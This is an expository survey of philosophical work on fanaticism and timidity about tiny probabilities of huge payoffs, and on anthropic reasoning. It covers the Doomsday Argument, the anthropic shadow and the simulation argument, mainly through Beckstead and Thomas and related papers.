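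An upper limit on the value of extending one person's life may be plausible. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on the value of adding more people less plausible. They are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, since additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad.

Expected utility theory offers another explanation. It ranks prospects by their expected utility, where utility rises with the value of an outcome, but not necessarily in proportion. A risk-averse person's utility rises more and more slowly as outcomes improve, but this alone doesn't prevent recklessness. Someone whose utility is the square root of the number of lives saved is risk-averse, yet still prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10²⁵ lives to saving one for certain. To avoid recklessness, utility must level off so quickly that it never exceeds some bound.

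Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory represents attitudes to risk with a separate function r, which transforms probabilities. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that a one-in-ten chance counts as only one in a hundred. A chance p of payoff y, with nothing otherwise, is worth r(p) × u(y), where u is utility. Since r(p) is above zero whenever p is, this value can grow without limit if u can. Buchak's theory is therefore reckless too, unless utility is bounded. Its defenders can't use risk aversion to explain the bound, because r already represents risk aversion.

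Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton propose ignoring outcomes whose probability is below some threshold, an idea that goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714. But an outcome's probability depends on how finely we describe it. A 50% chance of ten happy years can also be described as many tiny chances, each of ten happy years that differ slightly in their details. If we ignored each of those chances, we would have to treat the whole prospect as worthless.

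Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, "tail discounting", which uses a prospect's extreme outcomes only to break ties. An outcome counts as extreme if the probability of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. This solves the problem of fine descriptions, but the threshold still has absurd effects. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one with a probability just above it. And with a threshold of 0.00001, a tail discounter whose values have no upper limit will still give up any certain good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one.

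### What timidity costs

In a *Summary* of the paper, Tomi Francis writes that declining the devil's deals might not seem so bad when only your own lifespan is at stake, but timidity about saving other people is much harder to accept.

Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of activating a machine that will save 1,000 people. A timid theory might imply that a 9.9% chance of saving people is never better than this, however many would be saved. Now suppose the machine is changed so that it saves 10,000 people, but has a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. That seems much better. A second change makes it save 100,000, or 998 if there is a fault. After 1,000 such changes it saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, or nobody if there is a fault, so the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people. If every change is an improvement, the timid theory is wrong. Its defenders have to say that, at some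 point, a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many people does not make up for a 0.1% chance of saving one person fewer.

Timidity also makes the value of our actions depend on places we can't affect. Consider two options for creating good lives, where N is a trillion times n and p is more than a trillion times q.

| Option | With probability p | With probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | n lives | n lives | none |
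| Large | n + N lives | none | none |

A timid theory implies that in some such case Large is not better than Small, because Small has a slightly higher chance of success. But suppose that the n lives both options share in the first column are in a distant galaxy, and will exist with probability p whatever we do. Then choosing Small creates n lives with probability q, while choosing Large creates a trillion times as many with a probability more than a trillion times as high. It is hard to see how Large could not be better. Even someone who accepts modest violations of separability may find this one unacceptable.

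A bound on value also requires extreme caution at ordinary odds. Suppose a coin toss gives you 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ happy years bring you close enough to the limit, you should refuse to increase them to 10⁸⁰ when the increase would also add one second to the misery on tails.

A bound on value does not rule out favouring long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was just as good. If they are right, the world is so near the limit that a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may be better to choose a gamble that gives a similar benefit to just a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true, because the world would then be far from the limit and the benefit would count for more.

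### What recklessness costs

The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite.

Beckstead and Thomas derive a gamble of this kind from recklessness, without assuming expected value theory. Recklessness implies that for any payoff x₀, there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, then a payoff x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. Suppose a gamble gives a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ for every n ≥ 1. For each n, the gamble is at least as good as a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ alone, which is better than xₙ₋₁ for certain. So the gamble is better than each of its possible prizes.

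In his talk, Thomas illustrates the oddity with two independent copies of such a gamble. Whatever prize the second copy gave you, you would want to exchange it for the first copy, so it seems the first must be better. By the same reasoning, the second must be better than the first. Anyone who accepts a reckless theory has to reject this reasoning or deny that one option is at least as good as another when it would turn out at least as well whatever happened. This problem is more serious than the strangeness of long shots, which might only reflect our inability to imagine very large numbers. But it arises only for gambles with infinitely many possible prizes.

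Reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff for certain. For any finite payoff x and any chance p, there is a larger finite payoff y such that a chance p of y is better than x for certain, and a chance p of an infinite payoff is at least as good as a chance p of y. Evidence that a long shot will fail can eventually persuade a reckless person to give it up if the payoff is finite, but only complete certainty of failure can do so if the payoff is infinite. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything on a hopeless search for infinite value, because they never become certain that it is impossible.

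For now, this might not change much in practice. A flourishing civilisation would be well placed to find infinite value if there is any, so both aims favour humanity's survival. But it would change our reasons for acting. For example, the main reason not to smoke would be the chance of living until someone discovers how to give you infinite value.

### Uncertainty between moral theories

Rejecting recklessness as a theory might not be enough to avoid reckless preferences. Suppose that every theory you give any credence to ranks prospects by expected utility, and that your own preferences do too. Suppose also that you never go against the theories when they all agree, and that you prefer A to B if one theory ranks A higher and none ranks it lower. By a theorem of John Harsanyi's, your utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

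u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

All the weights are positive, so if one theory's utility is unbounded, yours is too. Suppose u₁ never exceeds 1 and has a weight of 1, while u₂ is the number of lives saved and has a weight of one in a billion. You will still prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10²² lives to saving a million for certain.

One way to avoid this conclusion is to follow only the theory you find most credible, as Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman recommend. Philosophers like Brian Weatherson can instead deny that moral uncertainty places any interesting requirements on our preferences. Beckstead and Thomas allow that their argument could count against using expected utility theory for moral uncertainty at all. That seems the natural conclusion for anyone who finds recklessness incredible, since a method that lets a one-in-a-billion credence settle such choices itself gives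 enormous weight to a tiny probability.

### Later arguments

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) concludes that we should accept fanaticism because rejecting it is worse. Those who reject it must either rank some structurally identical pairs of lotteries inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. They must also let events in ancient Egypt affect their rankings, and often ignore the ranking they already know they would accept if they learned more.

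The arguments from Egypt and from distant galaxies both rely on separability, but *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that full separability leads to a contradiction. Let W be a lottery that creates 2ⁿ happy lives with probability 1/2ⁿ, for each positive integer n. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one fewer life in each outcome, so W is better than either. Separability then implies that W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than X here and Y there.

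Russell links X and Y with an extra coin. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice W's number minus one, and on tails they swap. Each still has the right probabilities, but together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W. So either separability has exceptions, or something matters besides the number of happy lives. Restricted versions of separability can still support fanaticism if other assumptions are strengthened. Russell takes no side. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson replies that the premises of the Egyptian argument remain defensible.

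Kowalczyk's argument in *Saving Fanaticism* doesn't rely on distant galaxies. A rescue boat can either go to a small island with n people, which it is certain to reach, or head for a large island with m people, which it will reach with probability p. Suppose first that we don't know who is on which island and that every arrangement is equally likely. Each person's chance of rescue is n/(n + m) if the boat goes to the small island and pm/(n + m) if it heads for the large one. If pm is greater than n, heading for the large island gives everyone a better chance, however small p is. Since it doesn't seem to matter who survives, the same choice is better when we do know who is where.

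Even people who ignore tiny probabilities in their own lives would prefer a higher chance of rescue to a lower one. But the argument only covers people who already exist. It supports taking long shots at saving a great many of them, but leaves open whether we should take long shots for the sake of 10²⁰ people who might never exist.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, objects that the debate has focused on the wrong cases, because we rarely choose between a sure thing and a tiny chance. More often, a very good and a very bad outcome are both already fairly likely, and we can either improve things slightly for certain or shift the odds slightly toward the good one.

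Suppose someone would always rather add one unit of value to every outcome than move a 0.1% probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better. If they start with a million units for certain, they should be willing to accept a 0.1% chance of losing the million in return for one extra unit in every outcome. After 1,000 such exchanges, they would have 1,000 units for certain and no chance of the million.

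Tarsney proves in general that, if no outcome is the best or worst possible, nobody can reject every trade of this kind without having circular preferences or violating a minimal dominance principle. Bounded utility and tail discounting avoid both problems, so they don't always rule out giving enormous weight to a small shift in the odds. Petra Kosonen had already noticed this about tail discounting. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) defends a middle position, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and excludes only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite.

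### Wanting to make a difference

People often think about long shots in terms of what they will achieve themselves. In *On the desire to make a difference* (2024), Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Thomas argue that this can conflict with wanting the world to be better. In the 2022 working paper, they describe Evie, who has $1,000 to give away. She could spend it on reducing extinction risk, with perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of preventing extinction, or give it to a health charity that will probably do a modest amount of good. Many people in her position choose the charity and cite risk aversion.

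This reasoning works only if Evie is averse to risk in the difference she makes. Aversion to risk in how well the world goes could favour either choice, and might well strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes. A coin toss shows how the two attitudes differ. The table, adapted from one of the paper's examples, shows how good the world will be.

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
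| Safe | 20 | 10 |
| Risky | 10 | 21 |

Safe adds 10 either way. Risky adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so someone averse to risk in their own impact may well choose Safe. But with Safe, the world's total value has an even chance of being 10 or 20, while with Risky it has an even chance of being 10 or 21, which is clearly better.

Groups can do even worse. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each either save two lives while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both are averse to risk in their own impact, both may choose the safe option, together saving four lives and causing two small harms. If both had gambled, they would certainly have saved four lives and caused no harm.

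Greaves and colleagues don't claim that such preferences are always wrong. They suggest that people may want their own lives to be more meaningful, but that desire is different from benevolence.

### Does the case for reducing AI risk need recklessness?

Greaves and colleagues point out that Evie's odds are the odds that her donation makes the difference, not the odds of extinction. This is why work on extinction risk can look like the last of the devil's deals even if extinction itself is not so unlikely. Tarsney likewise describes the probability of catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war as "non-trivial", and says that a well-chosen project might reduce it very slightly.

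Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and that a million projects could together reduce this to 9%. In expectation, that would save 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, without counting any future people. Each project would, on average, lower the risk by one in a hundred million and save 80 present lives in expectation. One can support the whole effort without being reckless or assuming an astronomically large future, but whether it deserves priority depends on its cost and the alternatives.

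Tail discounting doesn't dismiss the effort either, because extinction and survival are both far too likely to count as extreme. Someone could still refuse to fund any one project because its chance of making a difference is negligible. But if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would achieve the full percentage point. Greaves and colleagues, citing Kosonen, say that ignoring small chances of making a difference leads to problems very similar to those of risk aversion about one's own impact.

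However, at odds of one in a trillion trillion, like Evie's, a chance of saving eight billion people is worth less than a trillionth of a life in expectation. For the donation to match saving one person for certain, about 10²⁴ future lives would have to be at stake, and Evie would have to be willing to give up a certain good for a chance that small. Thomas says that recklessness is especially favourable to longtermism, but that longtermism may well be true without it.

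It is also hard to know which of these cases a particular project resembles. Greaves and colleagues note that people working to reduce extinction risk from AI cannot learn from experiment and feedback as health charities can, so estimates of their effects involve much more guesswork. Kowalczyk imagines a reliable expert who says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion people, which is 1.25 lives in expectation. If the expert's margin of error is 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true figure could be from 0.25 to 2.25 lives, and even a donor who fully accepts fanaticism can't tell whether the donation is better than saving one person for certain.

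## How likely extinction is, and what our own existence tells us

The calculations so far took the probability of extinction as given. Normally we would estimate it from what we know about asteroids, volcanoes, weapons and so on. But some philosophers and physicists think our place in history is further evidence, which can change these estimates dramatically. Thomas has written three papers on this kind of reasoning. In two he defends ordinary estimates of risk, and in the other he argues that we are much more likely than not to be living in a computer simulation.

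### The Doomsday Argument

Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, explains the argument with round numbers. Suppose that humanity will either die out soon, after 200 billion people have lived, or last much longer and reach a total of 200 trillion. You give each possibility a credence, or degree of belief, of 1/2. Then you consider your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births, which Olum puts at about 60 billion. If you are like a random draw from everyone who will ever live, your chance of having exactly that rank is one in 200 billion if the total is small and one in 200 trillion if it is large. Your rank is therefore 1,000 times more likely if the total is small, and by Bayes's rule your new credence in the small total should be

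(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/1,000) ≈ 0.999.

Even someone who started with a 1% credence in early extinction would end up at 91%. Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed the Doomsday Argument, and Nick Bostrom named its main premise the Self-Sampling Assumption, which says that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers.

The same reasoning has bizarre consequences. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage but not kill everyone. We firmly resolve to colonise space if and only if it explodes. The reasoning then suggests that the star probably won't explode, because if it did we would be among the first tiny fraction of an enormous population. Olum takes this as a sign that the argument is wrong, but the example doesn't show where the mistake is.

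### Credence and chance

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, looks for the mistake in how we connect credences to chances. He starts from David Lewis's Principal Principle, according to which your credence in something should normally match what you know of its objective chance. If you know only that someone has tossed a fair coin, your credence in heads should be 1/2.

There are odd exceptions. Suzy is about to toss a fair coin and uses the name "Topper" for whichever side will come up. Topper is either heads or tails, so it has a 1/2 chance of coming up. Yet Suzy is certain that Topper will come up, because she defined the name that way. Words like "I" and "this" create the same problem. Suppose a coin toss sends Carlos to one of two dark sheds and his twin Ramon to the other, and both then forget which twin they are. Each twin had a 1/2 chance of being in the shed he is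 in, but each is certain that he is in "this shed".

One could exclude these cases by limiting the principle to what David Chalmers calls neutral hypotheses. Roughly, these describe the world from the outside, without words whose reference depends on facts the thinker may not know. "The coin lands heads" is neutral, so Suzy's credence in it should be 1/2. She knows that Topper is heads if and only if the coin lands heads, so her credence that Topper is heads should also be 1/2.

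But this makes the principle nearly useless, because it would then apply only to people who have no idea who or where they are. Everyone else knows things like "I am sitting", which no neutral statement captures. Thomas therefore lets your evidence include a statement of the form "I am G", provided that it picks out exactly one person at one time in every possibility that the rest of your evidence leaves open. His revised principle is

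Cr(H | E and "I am G") = ch(H | E),

where Cr is your credence, ch is the known chance, and H and E are neutral.

He applies it to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday, loses her memory of that day, and wakes again on Tuesday. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes, before she knows what day it is?

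There are three possibilities: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. If she learned that it was Monday, her evidence would leave one possible time for each result of the toss, so the principle would apply and her credence in heads should be 1/2. Before learning this, she must therefore consider "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" equally likely. Suppose she instead learned that it was either Monday after heads or Tuesday after tails. Her evidence would again leave one possible time for each result, so "heads and Monday" must also be as likely as "tails and Tuesday". All three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and her credence in heads should be 1/3.

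Many philosophers already accepted that answer. Adam Elga reached it by assuming that Beauty should be indifferent between Monday and Tuesday if the coin landed tails, while Thomas needs only the link between credence and chance. Those who answer 1/2 face a problem when Beauty learns that it is Monday. She must either give up the usual Bayesian way of updating or depart from the known chance of heads, even though she knows what day it is just as well as she did on Sunday.

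In Thomas's version of the doomsday case, there is a 1/2 chance that 100 billion people will ever live and a 1/2 chance that 100 quadrillion will. You learn that you are the 70 billionth. Proponents of the Doomsday Argument set your credence in early extinction at 1/2 before you learn this, whereas Thomas sets it at 1/2 afterwards, because your evidence picks out one person in each possible history only once you know your position. This implies that you should previously have thought the longer future a million times as likely as the shorter one. He admits that this sounds ridiculous, but you would have had essentially no idea who, where or when you were, so we shouldn't be surprised if strange conclusions follow.

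The principle concerns known chances, but nobody knows the objective chance that humanity will survive. Thomas suggests that ordinary judgements of plausibility work the same way. When we call two futures equally likely, we usually take for granted that we know who we are and when we live, so we don't need to adjust further for our birth rank.

### Is our existence evidence?

Olum reaches the same conclusion with an older argument that originated with Dennis Dieks. It adds the premise that you are more likely to exist if more people exist, which Bostrom calls the Self-Indication Assumption. Before considering your birth rank, you should therefore multiply the probability of each future by the number of people in it. In the first example, this favours the large total by 1,000 to 1. Your birth rank then favours the small total by the same ratio, so the probability of each is 1/2 again.

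Thomas agrees with the result but doubts the premise. The premise makes sense if someone picked the actual population at random from a stock of possible people, but that is hard to take seriously as cosmology. And if you can know that you exist without any investigation, it is unclear how your existence could be evidence for anything. Bostrom objects that a philosopher could use the premise to settle a question in physics. If one theory implies a trillion times as many observers as another, the philosopher could be almost certain that the theory with more observers is true before anyone ran an experiment.

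Thomas's view doesn't fully escape this objection. A large enough universe may contain exact duplicates of you and your surroundings, and then your evidence fits more than one person. Suppose the 100 quadrillion people in the longer future consist of a million distant groups, each a duplicate of the 100 billion people in the shorter one. Thomas accepts that you should then be extremely confident that the longer future is the real one, however much you can see through telescopes. He calls this the least satisfying part of his theory. Presumably he must also partly agree with the philosopher if the theory with more observers implies more duplicates of us.

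Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, agrees that our birth rank is not evidence of early extinction, but argues that our importance is. Suppose 10 billion people live during a dangerous period in which they can affect whether humanity survives, and nobody at any other time has as much influence. They make up 10% of all humans if humanity dies out early, after 100 billion people, but only 0.01% if it survives long enough to reach 100 trillion. If you are one of them and reason as if you were drawn at random from everyone who ever lives, your credence in early extinction rises from 5% to about 98%.

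Mogensen thinks the Self-Indication Assumption doesn't also cancel this, because that would be double counting. You already know that you are here now, and that exactly one person is here now whichever total is correct. A random person is 1,000 times more likely to be at this place and time if the total is small, so knowing that you are here now has already cancelled the assumption's boost for larger populations. It also implies that you were born before anyone who exists only in the longer future, so your exact birth rank adds no evidence. Your importance is new evidence, because being here now doesn't imply it, and no boost remains to cancel it.

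Thomas's paper doesn't discuss this argument, but it suggests a reply. Each twin is certain to be in "this shed", whichever shed it is, and you are certain to be "here" in the same way, so it is hard to see how "I am here now" could be evidence of anything. Thomas also shows that, on his principle, a fact about yourself favours a hypothesis only if that hypothesis raises the expected number of people the fact is true of. Mogensen assumes 10 billion important people either way, so learning that you are one of them should leave your credence at the known chance.

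Mogensen himself suggests that we could instead conclude that we have almost no power over humanity's long-run survival, and so are not especially important. He leans towards this view, but isn't sure whether it would make reducing extinction risk a low priority. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends the original argument. It claims that giving extra weight to larger populations does not defeat the argument once we consider how observers could be distributed across the universe. It concludes that the annual risk of global catastrophe is above 0.2%, which would amount to at least 18% over a century.

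### The anthropic shadow

If an event in Earth's past had permanently wiped out life, nobody would be here to discover it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that relying on the historical record therefore leads us to underestimate the risk of such events.

Suppose a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Then 50% of possible histories contain no eruption, 5% contain an eruption with survivors, and 45% contain an eruption with no survivors. Only one in 11 of the histories with survivors contains an eruption, so the true chance is 5.5 times what survivors would infer from their past. The discrepancy is greater for deadlier events. Ćirković and colleagues say we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity. Tegmark and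 Bostrom had made a similar point in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) about disasters that could destroy the Earth or even the observable universe.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and it doesn't matter in itself that we could not have had different evidence. In his simplest example, Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how biased it is. Each time it lands heads, there is a known chance that his dog will bark, but the dog never does. If Jacob hadn't seen the tosses, the silence would be evidence of few heads. But he has counted the heads, so he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence, and he should conclude that the chance of heads is close to the frequency he observed.

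Eruptions correspond to heads and extinction to a bark. Suppose the record shows one eruption in 11 periods, and life had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The table applies Thomas's analysis to two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption in each period. Under one it is 1/2, and under the other it is 1/11, the observed frequency.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Which it favours |
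|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 1/11, by about 280 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 0.39 | 0.099 | 1/2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.00054 | 0.039 | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right that, if we take our survival for granted, a record with few eruptions suggests a higher rate than the one observed. But our survival is also strong evidence that the rate is low. When we account for both, the best estimate is the observed frequency. Thomas compares leaving out the evidence from survival to trusting a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

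Jacob would still exist if the dog had barked, whereas we would not exist if there had been a fatal eruption. Thomas therefore imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption on Earth, but Jack could not. They now know the same things about Earth's history, except that one knows "I am Jack" and the other knows "I am Jill". Both exist on every hypothesis consistent with their shared evidence, so knowing which of them they are doesn't bear on the rate of eruptions, and Jack can trust the record if Jill can.

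The comparison between Jill and Jacob is more controversial because eruptions affect how many people will ever live, while Jacob's coin presumably doesn't. Thomas relies on the view from his 2021 paper that people in ordinary circumstances should match their credences to known chances, whatever the effect on total population. Someone who accepts the Doomsday Argument could reject this step, but they would then be worried about doomsday rather than about a bias in the geological record.

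The dispute affects actual estimates. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to estimate the annual risk of extinction from natural causes. Humans would be a million times as likely to have survived that long if the risk were one in 100 million than if it were about one in 14,000. The three researchers worried that this record would be weak evidence if humans needed most of those years to become able to study their own past. Thomas answers that surviving long enough to do so is also evidence of low risk, and that the original figures stand. The figures don't measure the risk from new technology, for which there is no long record.

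Toby Crisford had made much the same criticism in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, and thought the effect could hold only if there are many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves with a strangely chosen group of observers. In the comments on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about Thomas's paper, trammell considered one planet with at most two periods, where the risk of extinction between them is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. Someone alive in the second period should lower their credence in the 50% risk to 5/14, or about 0.357, whether they accept the Self-Sampling or the Self-Indication Assumption. Lukas Finnveden added a second planet and found that the Self-Sampling Assumption then gives 0.385, which makes survival slightly weaker evidence against the higher risk. They eventually agreed that this difference is a remnant of the Doomsday Argument. A real anthropic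 shadow would require us to compare ourselves only with people at the same stage of their civilisation's history, and neither knew of anyone who had argued for that.

Will Howard objected that a player who reaches the last round of a deadly game will always have seen a run of safe results, and so will always be overconfident. He withdrew the objection after simulating the game. Players who reach the end have all seen safe results, but they are also more likely than players at the start to be in a game that really is safe, and Bayes's rule accounts for this.

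### Are we living in a simulation?

Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument concerns the possibility that advanced civilisations will run computer simulations containing conscious people like us. If most people with experiences like ours are simulated, it seems that we probably are too. But this inference requires reason to believe that simulated people outnumber the others, and Bostrom's own credence in that is about a third. Evidence for it is also hard to get, because if we are in a simulation, we know little about the world outside it, including how many people live there and how many simulations they run.

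Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, avoids both problems by using the expected ratio of simulated to non-simulated people, calculated on the assumption that we are not simulated. On that assumption, what we know about physics, computers and human history is information about the real world. He counts only people living on minor variants of 21st-century Earth. He proves that, if we have no other relevant evidence, the odds that we are simulated are at least as high as this ratio.

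Suppose that, if we are not simulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody will ever simulate people like us and a 10% chance that there will be 100 simulated people for each real one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Now compare three possibilities:

- We are real and there are no simulated people like us. This is nine times as likely as being real in a world with simulations.
- We are real and there are 100 simulated people for each real one. Give this a weight of 1.
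- We are simulated and there are 100 simulated people for each real one. This is 100 times as likely as being real in the same world.

The odds that we are simulated are therefore at least 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, even though there are probably no simulations at all if we are real. As with long shots at enormous payoffs, a small probability can dominate the calculation if the numbers are large enough. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion simulated people for each real one would give odds of 1,000 to 1. Unlike the case for taking long shots, though, this result is about what to believe and doesn't depend on any view about how to value outcomes.

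The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that we have no other relevant evidence. We seem to know that the universe is more than ten billion years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators would probably find it easier to make a small world look like that than to simulate it all. So if we count only people whose worlds really are vast and mostly lifeless, few of them will be simulated, and the expected ratio falls. Counting everyone else too would leave out evidence that we are real.

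Internalists about evidence can answer this easily, because they hold that your evidence is essentially how things appear to you, and the universe would appear vast and lifeless either way. Thomas prefers externalism, on which evidence can include facts about the world outside your mind, such as the age of the universe. He tentatively suggests that externalists can still accept the conclusion. If appearances strongly suggest that we are simulated, perhaps we don't know how old the universe is. Or perhaps we do know, and our evidence shows that we are real, but it is still reasonable to doubt that we are real because we are so badly placed to tell. The second suggestion is a large concession, since it means someone could reasonably believe that they are simulated while their evidence supports the opposite.

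Bostrom and Preston Greene have claimed that if we discovered a laboratory running huge numbers of simulated worlds, or were about to run them ourselves, we should become confident that we are simulated. Thomas disagrees. Suppose a real world runs 100 simulations, each of these runs 100 more, and those run none. There are then 10,100 simulated worlds and one real one, but only the real world and its 100 direct simulations contain simulations themselves. If every world counts equally, the odds that you are simulated start at 10,100 to 1 and fall to 100 to 1 when you learn that your own world contains simulations.

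If we learned only that the laboratory appears to be running simulations, the odds that we are in a simulation would rise only if such appearances were more likely inside a simulation than outside. Thomas sees no reason to think they are. The discovery might well raise the expected ratio, but we would then have to compare only people who have made similar discoveries, and the ratio among them need not be higher than before.

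Thomas discusses only briefly what this means for the future. He quotes a suggestion by Jenkins that simulators would probably end a simulation once its inhabitants could run their own, to avoid simulations within simulations, and that planning beyond that point would be futile. Thomas calls this highly speculative, but he agrees that living in a simulation might carry its own risks, such as someone switching it off, and its own opportunities, such as restricting technological progress to make a shutdown less likely.
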